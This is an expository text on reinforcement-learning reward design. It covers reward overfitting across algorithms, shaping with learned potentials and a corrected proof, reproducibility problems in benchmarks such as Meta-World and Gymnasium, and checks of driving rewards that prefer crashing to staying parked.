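Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) advises that a reward should tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". For example, a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces might capture them even when doing so loses the game. A designer who followed this advice strictly would train on the task reward R alone.

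Designers depart from it mainly because R is often too rare to learn from. Booth and colleagues point out that Sutton and Barto do so themselves, in an algorithm that adds a bonus to encourage exploration. In 2009, Barto also worked with Singh and Lewis on searching for the best training reward. They argued that this reward need not be the same as fitness, the measure by which a designer judges the agent.

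In robotics, designers often care about how the robot moves as well as whether it completes the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A reward for this task is incomplete without a penalty on force, even though the penalty specifies how to scratch.

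Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the problem (R) and once as a setting of the learning algorithm (R + F). The textbook advice then applies to R, and F can be whatever helps a particular agent learn. But F may need retuning whenever the algorithm changes.

### Reward overfitting

Trial and error usually tests a reward in only one learning context, meaning one algorithm with its settings in one environment. Reward overfitting occurs when a reward works well in that context but poorly in others. The name comes from the term for when a model fits its training data but fails on new data.

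Let M(r, D) be the average task performance of agents trained on reward r in a set of contexts D. Booth and colleagues call a reward r₁ overfit to the contexts D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

M(r₁, D₁) > M(r₂, D₁)

M(r₁, D) < M(r₂, D)

Here D is the wider range of contexts from which D₁ comes. For example, suppose two rewards and two algorithms give these success rates, in percent:

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Average |
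|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Reward 2 | 70 | 80 | 75 |

A designer who works only with algorithm A will choose reward 1. Reward 2 is better on average, so reward 1 is overfit to algorithm A. This does no harm if nobody uses the reward with another algorithm.

It does matter when comparing algorithms. With reward 1, A leads by 50 points, and with reward 2, B leads by 10. If each algorithm gets the reward that suits it best, A leads 90 to 80.

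Ablation studies, which remove one component of a method to measure its contribution, have the same problem. Suppose B is A without one component, and a team tuned reward 1 with that component in place. The team would report that removing the component lowers performance by 50 points. If they retuned the reward after removing it, performance would fall by only 10.

### Ranking thousands of rewards in a small grid

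Booth and colleagues tested how common such reversals are in Hungry Thirsty, a grid adapted from the 2009 work. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. On each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and when the agent is not thirsty, and it stops hunger for one step. The agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and has to return to the water to drink. Task performance is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

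Each reward consists of four values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| State | Task reward | Best reward in the 2009 work | One practitioner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The 2009 reward treats drinking as a subgoal, because a hungry agent loses less per step once it is no longer thirsty.

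The researchers built candidate rewards from nine possible values between −1 and 1 and excluded those that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained Q-learning agents on each one for 2,000 episodes, varying the discount factor and the learning rate (the step size α), with ten runs per setting. The score was the total number of non-hungry steps during training, so it reflects learning speed as well as the final policy.

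Training neural networks on every reward would have taken too long, so the comparison of algorithms used 107 rewards that practitioners had written by hand. The algorithms were Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a refinement of DQN) and A2C (a policy-gradient method with a critic).

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

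| Contexts compared | Number of rewards | τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

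Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.12 means that two rewards rank in the same order in two contexts about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of the disagreement is noise, because two rankings from ten runs each would differ even in the same context. But the most extreme differences between settings were real, and remained large over 1,000 further runs.

One extreme difference between algorithms shrank on retesting. With reward values of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, listed in the same order as the table of states, DDQN first scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107. Over 30 further runs, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000. When researchers retest the largest of many differences, they can expect it to shrink.

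### Why the rankings change

A reward's performance can depend on the discount factor. A reward of 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 otherwise, scored about 12,600 at γ = 0.99 and 94,300 at γ = 0.8. The agent's initial value estimates probably explain the difference. Losing 1 on every step forever is worth −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −5 at γ = 0.8. If the estimates start at 0, they are far too optimistic at γ = 0.99, so the agent spends much longer trying out poor actions.

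With the values −0.05, −0.1, 1 and 0.5, the effect reversed, and the score was about 99,100 at γ = 0.99 and 9,900 at γ = 0.5. This reward makes a hungry agent lose an extra 0.05 per step after drinking. At γ = 0.5, that loss adds up to about 0.10 on a five-step walk to the food, while the discounted benefit of eating is only about 0.03, so the optimal policy is to stay thirsty. Here the discount factor changes which behaviour the reward favours, not just how fast the agent learns it. Potential-based shaping would prevent the change in favoured behaviour but not the effect on learning speed.

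One reward did well at all three discount factors. It gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not, so it was the task reward scaled down, with a small penalty per step. It was the best reward at γ = 0.99, and over 1,000 runs it matched the reward that had ranked first at γ = 0.5 and clearly beat the one that had ranked first at γ = 0.8. With the higher learning rate, though, it scored about 53,800, compared with 76,700 for the best reward. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task reward. In this grid, where agents can learn from R alone, these results support the textbook advice.

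### Thirty practitioners and one hour

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, to train an agent for Hungry Thirsty. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could see graphs of task performance and the return on their own reward. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone, but 97 percent of participants shaped it anyway. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

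The researchers then computed an optimal policy for each submitted reward and checked whether that policy performed as well as the optimal policy for the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53 percent, would have led even a perfect learner to the wrong behaviour in that layout.

The study also reports that 15 of the 22 participants (68 percent) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easiest layout had overfitted their rewards. The researchers retrained agents on each person's rewards using DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings. They counted a submitted reward as overfit if a reward the same person had rejected beat it by at least 20,000 non-hungry steps with any of the three algorithms. In the clearest case, a participant rejected a reward that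 scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

That test is lenient. A gap of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is 4 steps per 200-step episode, and a rejected reward had to win by that much under just one of three algorithms. The test also leaves out the algorithm and settings the person had chosen, so it cannot confirm that the final reward was better with them, as the formal definition requires. When the researchers compared averages over the three algorithms instead, they counted 11 of 24 people, or 46 percent.

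### Judging each state by itself

Most participants (83 percent) chose reward values by ranking the states from best to worst. But the agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, so a mediocre state that it can stay in may be worth more than a good one that is hard to reach. Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

The practitioner's reward in the table of states is highest, 1, when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, and lowest, −1, when it is both. The problem is that the agent gets 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which it can collect on every step by standing at the water and drinking.

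In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food can be nine steps away. A successful round trip of that length earns about 2.7 on the way there and 10 during roughly ten steps of eating, then loses 9 on the walk back, when the agent is thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. The true average is lower, because the agent often becomes thirsty before it reaches the food. Drinking forever is therefore optimal, for the same reason that a survival bonus can make stalling optimal.

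Participants did not always avoid the problem, even when they knew about it. One said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", since the agent would stay at the water to collect it, but this participant's final reward still gave 0.5 for that state.

### Evidence from larger tasks

The grid shows that rankings of rewards can change almost completely between contexts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other tasks. Its rewards have only four values, none of which depends on the agent's position. Robot rewards often have many more terms, which leaves more room for overfitting. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a study in which 11 practitioners tested an aid for choosing between rewards, used a version of the same grid.

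A reversal like the one in the two-by-two example has occurred on a simulated humanoid robot. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained the robot with PPO and with their own algorithm, also called FastTD3, which learns from a replay buffer. A reward tuned for PPO gave a natural walk with PPO but abrupt arm movements with FastTD3. With stronger penalties, FastTD3 produced a smooth walk, but PPO learned slowly and its walk was too slow to be useful. The evidence comes from one robot, and the researchers judged the results by how the walk looked. They kept the PPO-tuned reward for their other simulated comparisons. This probably favoured PPO, so reward tuning is unlikely to explain why FastTD3 trained faster there.

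In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) studied the dependence more systematically. They trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft. For each pair of one algorithm setting and one reward weight, they tested 10,000 combinations of their values. The best weight for distance to the landing platform depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed and was mostly near zero.

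They then compared automatic searches with equal budgets. On a simulated humanoid trained with SAC, the median distance score was 3,273 with default values, 4,881 after tuning only the algorithm, 5,284 after tuning only the reward weights, and 6,033 after tuning both. Tuning both also helped a robot arm wipe a table, but it generally gave no further improvement on two easier tasks.

Changing the reward can also hurt one algorithm much more than another without reversing the ranking of rewards. In *Machine Intelligence on the Edge* (2025), agents located patterns in heart signals. Replacing a simple count of hits and errors with the F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, made PPO's training slower and less stable but barely affected its final result. SAC's result fell by more than 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone comparing the two algorithms with only the F1 reward would have badly underestimated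 SAC.

Some comparisons change little when the reward changes. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) ranked seven world models, which are learned simulators for training robots, under three designs of learned reward. The rankings were similar, and the highest rank correlation between two designs was 0.957. But all three designs were meant to reward success at the same tasks, so they probably differed less than the rewards in the grid.

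Automated search can also overfit. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found rewards for a quadcopter and a robot arm that did very well under the search conditions but could generalise poorly. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a reward selected for PPO transferred to one new task, but when a free reset action was added to the environment, agents trained on that reward did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone.

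How much the choice of reward matters also depends on the learner's ability. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used PPO with default settings on its robot-arm tasks because a stronger learner solves several of them with almost any reasonable reward. Reward overfitting is therefore likely to matter most on tasks that the learner can barely solve.

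## Repeating published results on shaped rewards

Anyone who wants to build on a published shaping reward needs to know whether rerunning the same code gives the same result, whether a new implementation written from the paper's description does too, and whether the stated guarantee holds. A correct theorem about optimal policies doesn't make a speed-up repeatable. A speed-up can also reappear in completely rewritten code even though the guarantee is false, as happened with one method from 2015.

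### Turning advice into a potential

Potential-based shaping requires the designer to rate states or actions, but people often find it easier to name the behaviour they want, such as "step right". When they translate this advice into a potential by hand, the intended encouragement can cancel out. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the agent takes the action in one state, arrives in the other and takes it again, the undiscounted shaping reward for the first step is 1 − 1 = 0.

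Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, had the agent learn a suitable potential instead. The expert writes any reward function R†, such as 1 for each step right. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent keeps a second table Φ(s, a), which it trains on the advice with the sign reversed:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R† + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

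Here β is a step size. The shaping reward is the change in this potential, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), computed with the newest Φ for (s′, a′) and the previous Φ for (s, a). Once Φ has converged, Φ(s, a) equals −R† plus the discounted average of Φ(s′, a′), so the average shaping reward equals R†. The agent therefore receives the advice the expert wrote.

The rewards also telescope, as they do for other time-varying potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that shaping lowers each action's value by its initial potential, Φ₀(s, a). If Φ starts at 0 everywhere, then no correction is needed, and an agent that picks the action with the highest learned Q ends up with an optimal policy for R.

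The experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The advice gave 1 for every step right or down. An agent that received this advice as a direct reward found a loop and got worse over time. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal sooner than one without advice.

The other test was cart-pole, where the advice gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 10,000, that the pole stayed up in the last tenth of training. Each figure is an average over 50 runs.

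| Shaping reward | Best γ for each method | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used as a fixed potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential learned from the advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The learned potential did best in both columns. Its best discount factor was 0.4, while the other three shaping methods did best at 0.99. Anyone who repeated the experiment without knowing these discount factors could get very different results, especially for the fixed potential, which falls from 8,618 steps to 80.

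### A speed-up that held and a guarantee that failed

Behboudian and four co-authors, one of them Harutyunyan, repeated both tests in 2020. For the grid they used the original settings. For cart-pole they used the version in OpenAI Gym, a library of test environments, which differs from the original in several ways:

- An episode ends when the cart leaves the track. In the original, the cart bounced back.
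- The agent earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. In the original, it earned 0 and received a penalty when the pole fell.
- An episode lasts at most 200 steps, compared with 10,000.

The agent with the learned potential again learned faster than the agent without advice on both tasks. The cart-pole scores are not directly comparable with those from 2015, but finding a speed-up despite such changes is better evidence for the method than an exact repeat would be.

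Behboudian and colleagues then found a mistake in the proof. The sum of the shaping rewards is −Φ₀(s, a) only for the first action the agent ever takes. For an action it takes at a later time t, the sum is −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that time. The agent therefore has to choose the action with the highest value of

learned Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a)

Starting Φ at zero does not remove this correction, because Φ soon moves away from zero.

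In the corridor, for example, with γ = 0.9, stepping right from square 9 into the goal has a value of 1, and stepping left has a value of 0.81. Suppose the expert wrongly advises stepping left, and Φ for that action has fallen from 0 to −0.5, while Φ for stepping right is still 0. The correct shaped values are then 1 for stepping right and 0.81 + 0.5 = 1.31 for stepping left. An agent that adds the initial potential, 0, to these values steps left. An agent that adds the current potential recovers the value of 0.81 for stepping left, so it steps right into the goal.

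The 2015 paper's result about averages also points to the problem. If the shaping reward comes to equal R† on average, an agent that chooses actions by learned Q alone maximises R + R†, as if the designer had added the advice directly. Unless the agent corrects its choice of action, the method cannot both deliver arbitrary advice in full and leave the optimal policy unchanged.

To test this, Behboudian and colleagues used a grid of four squares. The goal gave a reward of 1, γ was 0.3, and the expert gave 1 for every move away from the goal. If the agent received this advice directly, finishing from a neighbouring square would be worth 1, while stepping away and back forever would be worth 1 / (1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not reach the optimal policy, and more exploration early in training did not help. With the current potential added to the Q-values, the agent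 found the shortest route despite the bad advice.

On Cart Pole, Hu and colleagues' agent also did poorly when it converted a harmful reward into a learned potential in this way, but that could have been due to slow learning. The four-square grid is more informative because its optimal policy is obvious and an ordinary agent finds it within a few episodes.

The fault could not show up in the original experiments because they used only helpful advice. In cart-pole, an agent that keeps collecting advice rewards also keeps the pole up, so a loop does little harm. The 20-by-20 grid was a stricter test, since direct advice misled the agent there. With γ = 0.99 and a goal reward of 1, walking to the goal has a discounted return of about 32 under R + R†, compared with about 50 for stepping right and left forever. The learned potential should eventually have caused the same loop, but each run lasted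 only 100 episodes and the step size for Q shrank throughout, so the agent may have settled on a good route before Φ converged.

### What the correction cost

The corrected method is safe, but it no longer speeds up learning. When the expert in the four-square grid rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to a delay between the two tables. Helpful advice keeps pushing Φ further below zero. Suppose Φ for the advised action was −0.2 when the agent last updated its Q-value, so that Q includes a matching 0.2. If Φ has since fallen to −0.5, adding it to Q makes the advised action look 0.3 worse than it is. Even without the delay, the two amounts would cancel, and the agent would choose as though it had received no advice.

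Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward R and learns a separate value for the advice, which this time keeps its original sign. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξ × advice value(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so it reaches 0 after about C episodes. From then on the agent acts on Q alone, and the usual convergence results for the learning algorithm apply, provided the agent still explores enough.

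In the four-square grid, PIES found the optimal policy with bad advice and learned slightly faster with good advice. It also sped up learning on the larger grid and on cart-pole, where the researchers tested only good advice. They tuned C to the advice, using 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice in the small grid. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot tune C this way. With C = 50, bad advice would influence the agent for ten times as long, and the researchers didn't test how that would affect learning.

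### Seeds and codebases

The advice case involved small tasks and simple learners. With neural networks, even results without shaping can be difficult to repeat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) documented this for the algorithms commonly used at the time.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" (Henderson et al., 2018) reports ten training runs of TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The runs differed only in their random seed. Averaging them in two groups of five produced two learning curves so far apart that the difference was significant in a t-test (p = 0.0016). The p-value is probably too small, because the test covered the whole of training and neighbouring points on a learning curve are not independent. But a reader who saw the two curves labelled "with shaping" and "without shaping" would have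 concluded that the shaping worked. Some papers of the period averaged fewer than five runs, and some reported only the best few.

Different implementations of the same algorithm also gave different results. The table shows final returns averaged over five runs, all with networks of the same size. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG is an algorithm that learns Q-values from a replay buffer.

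| Algorithm | Program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO | rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG | rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

OpenAI's version of TRPO had the highest TRPO score on Hopper and the lowest on HalfCheetah. Suppose a team adds a shaping reward to TRPO and reaches 1,500 on HalfCheetah. That is seven times the score of OpenAI's version, but the original version scores higher without any shaping. A comparison is therefore informative only if the agents with and without the shaping reward use the same version of TRPO.

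Henderson and colleagues also multiplied every reward by a constant. A positive constant cannot change which policy is optimal, but it had a large effect on DDPG. On HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. In other environments the effects followed no consistent pattern, and they changed when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Published work often multiplied rewards by 0.1, and a paper that omits this constant leaves out a setting that can determine whether the agent learns at all.

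Two environments that Henderson and colleagues tested show why the return alone can mislead. Hopper gives a bonus for each step the robot stays up, and DDPG learned to survive for the full 1,000 steps and collect about 1,000 in bonuses. In Swimmer, where a jointed robot should propel itself through a fluid, an agent could earn about 130 by curling up and flailing. In both cases, the rising learning curve looked like progress. They recommend showing videos of the trained agent alongside its returns.

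These experiments are from 2017, but researchers have since found the same kind of sensitivity in newer methods. Besides the reward overfitting that Booth and colleagues measured, the largest documented effects come from differences between environments with the same name.

### One robot in two benchmarks

In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared the Hopper in OpenAI Gym with the Hopper in DeepMind's Control Suite, another widely used benchmark. In both, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. They trained each algorithm with 30 seeds, far more than most studies use.

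SAC learned to hop in Gym but did poorly in the Control Suite. MBPO and ALM, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, matched or beat SAC in Gym but received no reward in the Control Suite. Switching benchmarks therefore reversed the ranking, and the papers that introduced these algorithms had all reported results from Gym.

The rewards are part of the difference between Gym and the Control Suite. Gym gives a survival bonus and a reward for forward speed, subtracts a small penalty for effort, and ends the episode when the robot falls. The Control Suite keeps every reward between 0 and 1 and lets the episode continue after a fall, so a fallen robot can keep earning 0 for hundreds of steps. The Control Suite's robot also has an extra joint.

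Voelcker and colleagues tried to isolate one of these factors by switching off the early ending in Gym. SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, but MBPO did poorly. Early ending therefore explains part of MBPO's failure but not ALM's. The experiment does not separate the effect of the reward formula from that of the extra joint.

How episodes end can affect what an algorithm learns even if the algorithm ignores the reward. DIAYN learns a set of behaviours that a second network can tell apart. In the Gym version, where a fall ends the episode, it learned varied hops and flips. In the Control Suite, it learned to drop immediately into different static poses, because still poses are easy to distinguish and a fall doesn't end the episode.

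### Meta-World's two sets of rewards

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or placing an object on a target. Researchers judge agents by their success rate but train them on intermediate rewards for reaching, grasping and moving the object. After the benchmark's release, its developers overwrote these rewards with a new set, now called V2, without documenting the change in a way that later researchers noticed.

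The two sets differ greatly in scale. In the pick-and-place task, the original V1 reward rises to about 1,200 per step on success, while the V2 reward rises to 10. The developers adapted this task's V1 reward to make the V1 rewards for the other tasks. They designed V2 so that every task has rewards between 0 and 10 and similar returns.

*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) attributed differences between its baseline results and those in the original Meta-World paper to the rewrite, and identified the exact code version it used. Other papers continued to compare V1 scores with V2 scores. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by training the same algorithms on both sets of rewards, with ten seeds each.

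The table gives success rates in percent for three network designs that share knowledge between tasks. One agent learned either 10 or 50 tasks. The published figures all come from the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Method | Tasks | Published | Trained on V1 | Trained on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 10 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 10 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 10 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |
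| SM | 50 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 50 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 50 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

SM's published scores almost exactly match its results with V1 rewards, while MOORE's are closer to its results with V2. In the published scores on ten tasks, MOORE leads SM by 16.9 percentage points. When both train on V2 rewards, SM leads by 1.7. Most of this 18.6-point change comes from the rewards, since SM scores 13.1 points above its published result when trained on V2. The remaining 5.5 points come from MOORE scoring lower in the new implementation than in its original paper.

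On 50 tasks, by contrast, MOORE's published lead of 11.9 points over SM becomes a deficit of 0.5, but only 4.8 points of that change come from SM's gain under the V2 rewards. The other 7.6 come from MOORE's lower score in the new implementation. A difference between reward versions and a failure to reproduce a score can therefore change a comparison in the same way, and only new runs can separate them.

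Every multi-task method tested did better with V2. McLean and colleagues attribute this to the Q-values, which are harder to learn when some tasks have much larger returns than others. For one method, the Q-value error was far lower with V2. But V2 also changed the formulas, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from scale alone.

Among algorithms that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks, MAML did about equally well with both sets of rewards, while RL² did much worse with V1. MAML estimates values by fitting a linear function to each new batch of data, which probably kept the size of its updates stable. RL² receives its past rewards as input, so unscaled rewards in the hundreds went straight into its network.

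McLean and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of the PCGrad method. They think its authors used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. If so, nobody can repeat the original experiment, even with the original code. To prevent this from happening again, the new release offers the V1 and V2 rewards as named options instead of adding a third set. Its authors also advise researchers to run baselines themselves instead of copying scores from earlier papers.

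### Reward terms that changed in Gymnasium

The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, and marks changes to an environment with a version number, as in Hopper-v5. Its *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists errors corrected in version 5 of the library's simulated robots. Two of these errors concern intermediate rewards.

Some environments had given the robot the survival bonus on every step, even after it had fallen. Because a fall normally ends the episode, the agent received one extra bonus per fall. If a researcher turned that rule off, a fallen robot would have kept collecting the bonus until the time limit. The Farama Foundation says agents learn faster with the correction, but the announcement includes no figures.

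A bug in the code had always made a penalty for contact forces 0, so papers that included this penalty in their reward formula described a reward their agents never received. Fixing the bug changes the training reward for anyone who upgrades, even though the documented formula stays the same.

The records of the separate reward terms also contained errors. The entry for the effort penalty sometimes held the contact penalty instead, or left out the weight. A researcher who used these records to calculate how much of the return came from shaping could have got the wrong answer even if the training run was correct.

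Two papers can use the same version of an environment but different rewards, because users can change the reward when they create the environment. For Hopper-v5, the Farama Foundation's documentation lists adjustable weights for forward speed (1 by default), effort (0.001) and survival (1), and a setting for whether a fall ends the episode. Maze tasks in a companion library have a setting that lets the agent keep collecting reward while it stays near the goal, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes*.

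Code outside the reward function can also affect the reward scale. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* report that, until version 1.3.0 in April 2026, the standard tool for normalising rewards worked differently when several copies of an environment ran in parallel. A researcher who moved from one copy to many could have changed the scale without editing the reward function.

Since version 1.0.0, released in October 2024, a finished parallel environment restarts by default on the next step instead of within the same step. The recorded data therefore contain a jump from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. Code that computes a shaping reward for every pair of consecutive states must leave out this jump.

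In the corridor, suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left, divided by 10, and γ is 0.9. If time runs out on square 9 and the next episode starts on square 0, the jump produces a false shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) − (−0.1) = −0.8. The agent would seem to be penalised by almost the whole value of the goal for getting close to it. Version 1.1 lets users choose between the old and new behaviour, so the library version alone no longer shows which one an experiment used.

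Repeating older work is also becoming less convenient. Versions 2 and 3 of the simulated robots still run, but since June 2025 they have been in a separate package that depends on an unmaintained simulator interface. A researcher who installs the current library and picks the newest Hopper will train on a different reward from the one in most papers before 2024.

### What a paper needs to state

A description can sound complete and still fit several reward functions. Suppose a paper says that its agent "receives a potential-based reward for approaching the goal, with a weight of 0.5". The potential is then −0.5 times the distance, and γ is 0.99. A robot two metres from the goal moves one centimetre closer. Its shaping reward depends on two details that the sentence leaves out:

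| Unit of distance | With γ in the formula | Without γ |
|---|---|---|
| Metres | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Centimetres | 1.495 | 0.5 |

The largest value is about 300 times the smallest. If the goal reward is 1, then in the bottom row, an agent receives at least half that much for moving one centimetre. In the top row, including γ triples the reward to 0.015, but a robot that stood still would also receive two thirds of that amount.

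To let others repeat a result with a shaped reward, a paper therefore needs to give:

- The exact formula for R and for F, with signs, caps and any discount factor. If the potential changes during training, readers also need to know when it changes and how the code treats stored transitions. If the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses actions, that rule belongs here too.
- The unit and typical range of every quantity in the formula. Angles in degrees and radians differ by a factor of 57.
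- The weight of each term, any schedule for changing it, and the other values the designers tried. The discount factor and learning rate for each method belong with the weights, because the best values can differ between shaped and unshaped agents.
- What happens at the end of an episode. This includes the potential at the goal, after a failure and at the time limit, whether value estimates carry on past the time limit, and how parallel environments restart.
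- Any scaling, clipping or normalisation, and whether it applies to R and F separately or to their sum.
- The environment's name and version, the version of the library, and every setting that differs from the default.

A full list of settings cannot replace the code. The three TRPO programs that Henderson and colleagues compared used the same listed settings but differed in details such as how they trained the value estimate. Publishing the code and the task reward from every run lets others check whether a different result comes from the shaping reward, the implementation or the seeds.

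## Checking a reward before training

A designer can find many faults in a reward without training an agent. In the quickest check, which takes a few minutes on paper, the designer writes down several possible episodes, adds up the rewards in each, and sees whether the better episodes have higher returns. A useful set includes a success, a failure partway through, and an episode in which the agent does nothing. It also helps to include a loop and a long wait just short of the goal, since designers have overlooked both before.

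The designer should score each episode twice, once with the task reward R and once with R + F, where F is the shaping reward. If the ranking of episodes is wrong under R, the task reward needs correcting. If the ranking is wrong only when F is added, the fault is in the shaping reward.

### Crashing or staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied such checks to published rewards for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and reconstructed the rewards of ten in detail, largely by writing to the researchers. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

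Nine of the ten rewards allowed a comparison of three outcomes: the car arrives, it drives well until it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. Almost anyone would rank staying parked above a guaranteed crash, but seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. The table shows undiscounted returns for five of the nine rewards.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
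| City driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the penalty for speed. Its later calculations match −2,342.)

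The CARLA reward gives 1 for each metre of progress, so a car wrecked halfway along a one-kilometre route has already earned 500. It gains 3 more for its speed, but loses 2 for leaving its lane and only 0.00002 for the crash.

Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, but the gaps are too wide for other reasonable assumptions to close. One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

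The last two rewards in the table rank the three drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues also examined how much risk they tolerate. They calculated the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

return for parking = p × return for arriving + (1 − p) × return for crashing

For driving through a crowd, p is 0.962, or about 25 safe trips per crash. Each trip is 40 metres long, so driving has a higher expected return than parking if the car travels more than 1.02 kilometres per collision. For the intersection, the threshold is 0.11 kilometres. By the paper's rough estimate, even a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has a crash rate about 2,000 times lower than the crowd reward's break-even rate. The CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million to break even at that driver's crash rate.

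A penalty that large could teach an unskilled agent never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the correct penalty in the task reward and training with a smaller one that rises to the full value as the agent improves. This plan would not work with reward clipping. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving, which clipping could make equal in size.

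These sums leave out discounting, so a designer should repeat them with the discount factor used in training. At 60 kilometres an hour and ten steps a second, the halfway crash comes after 300 steps. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces its penalty to about 5 percent of the original value.

The same method works on suspicious behaviour in a trained agent. Knox and colleagues recommend copying the recorded episode, changing the copy just enough to remove the behaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

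### Searching for loops

Hand-picked episodes reveal only the faults a designer thinks of. If the task, or a simplified version of it, has few states, a program can check every loop for a positive total shaping reward.

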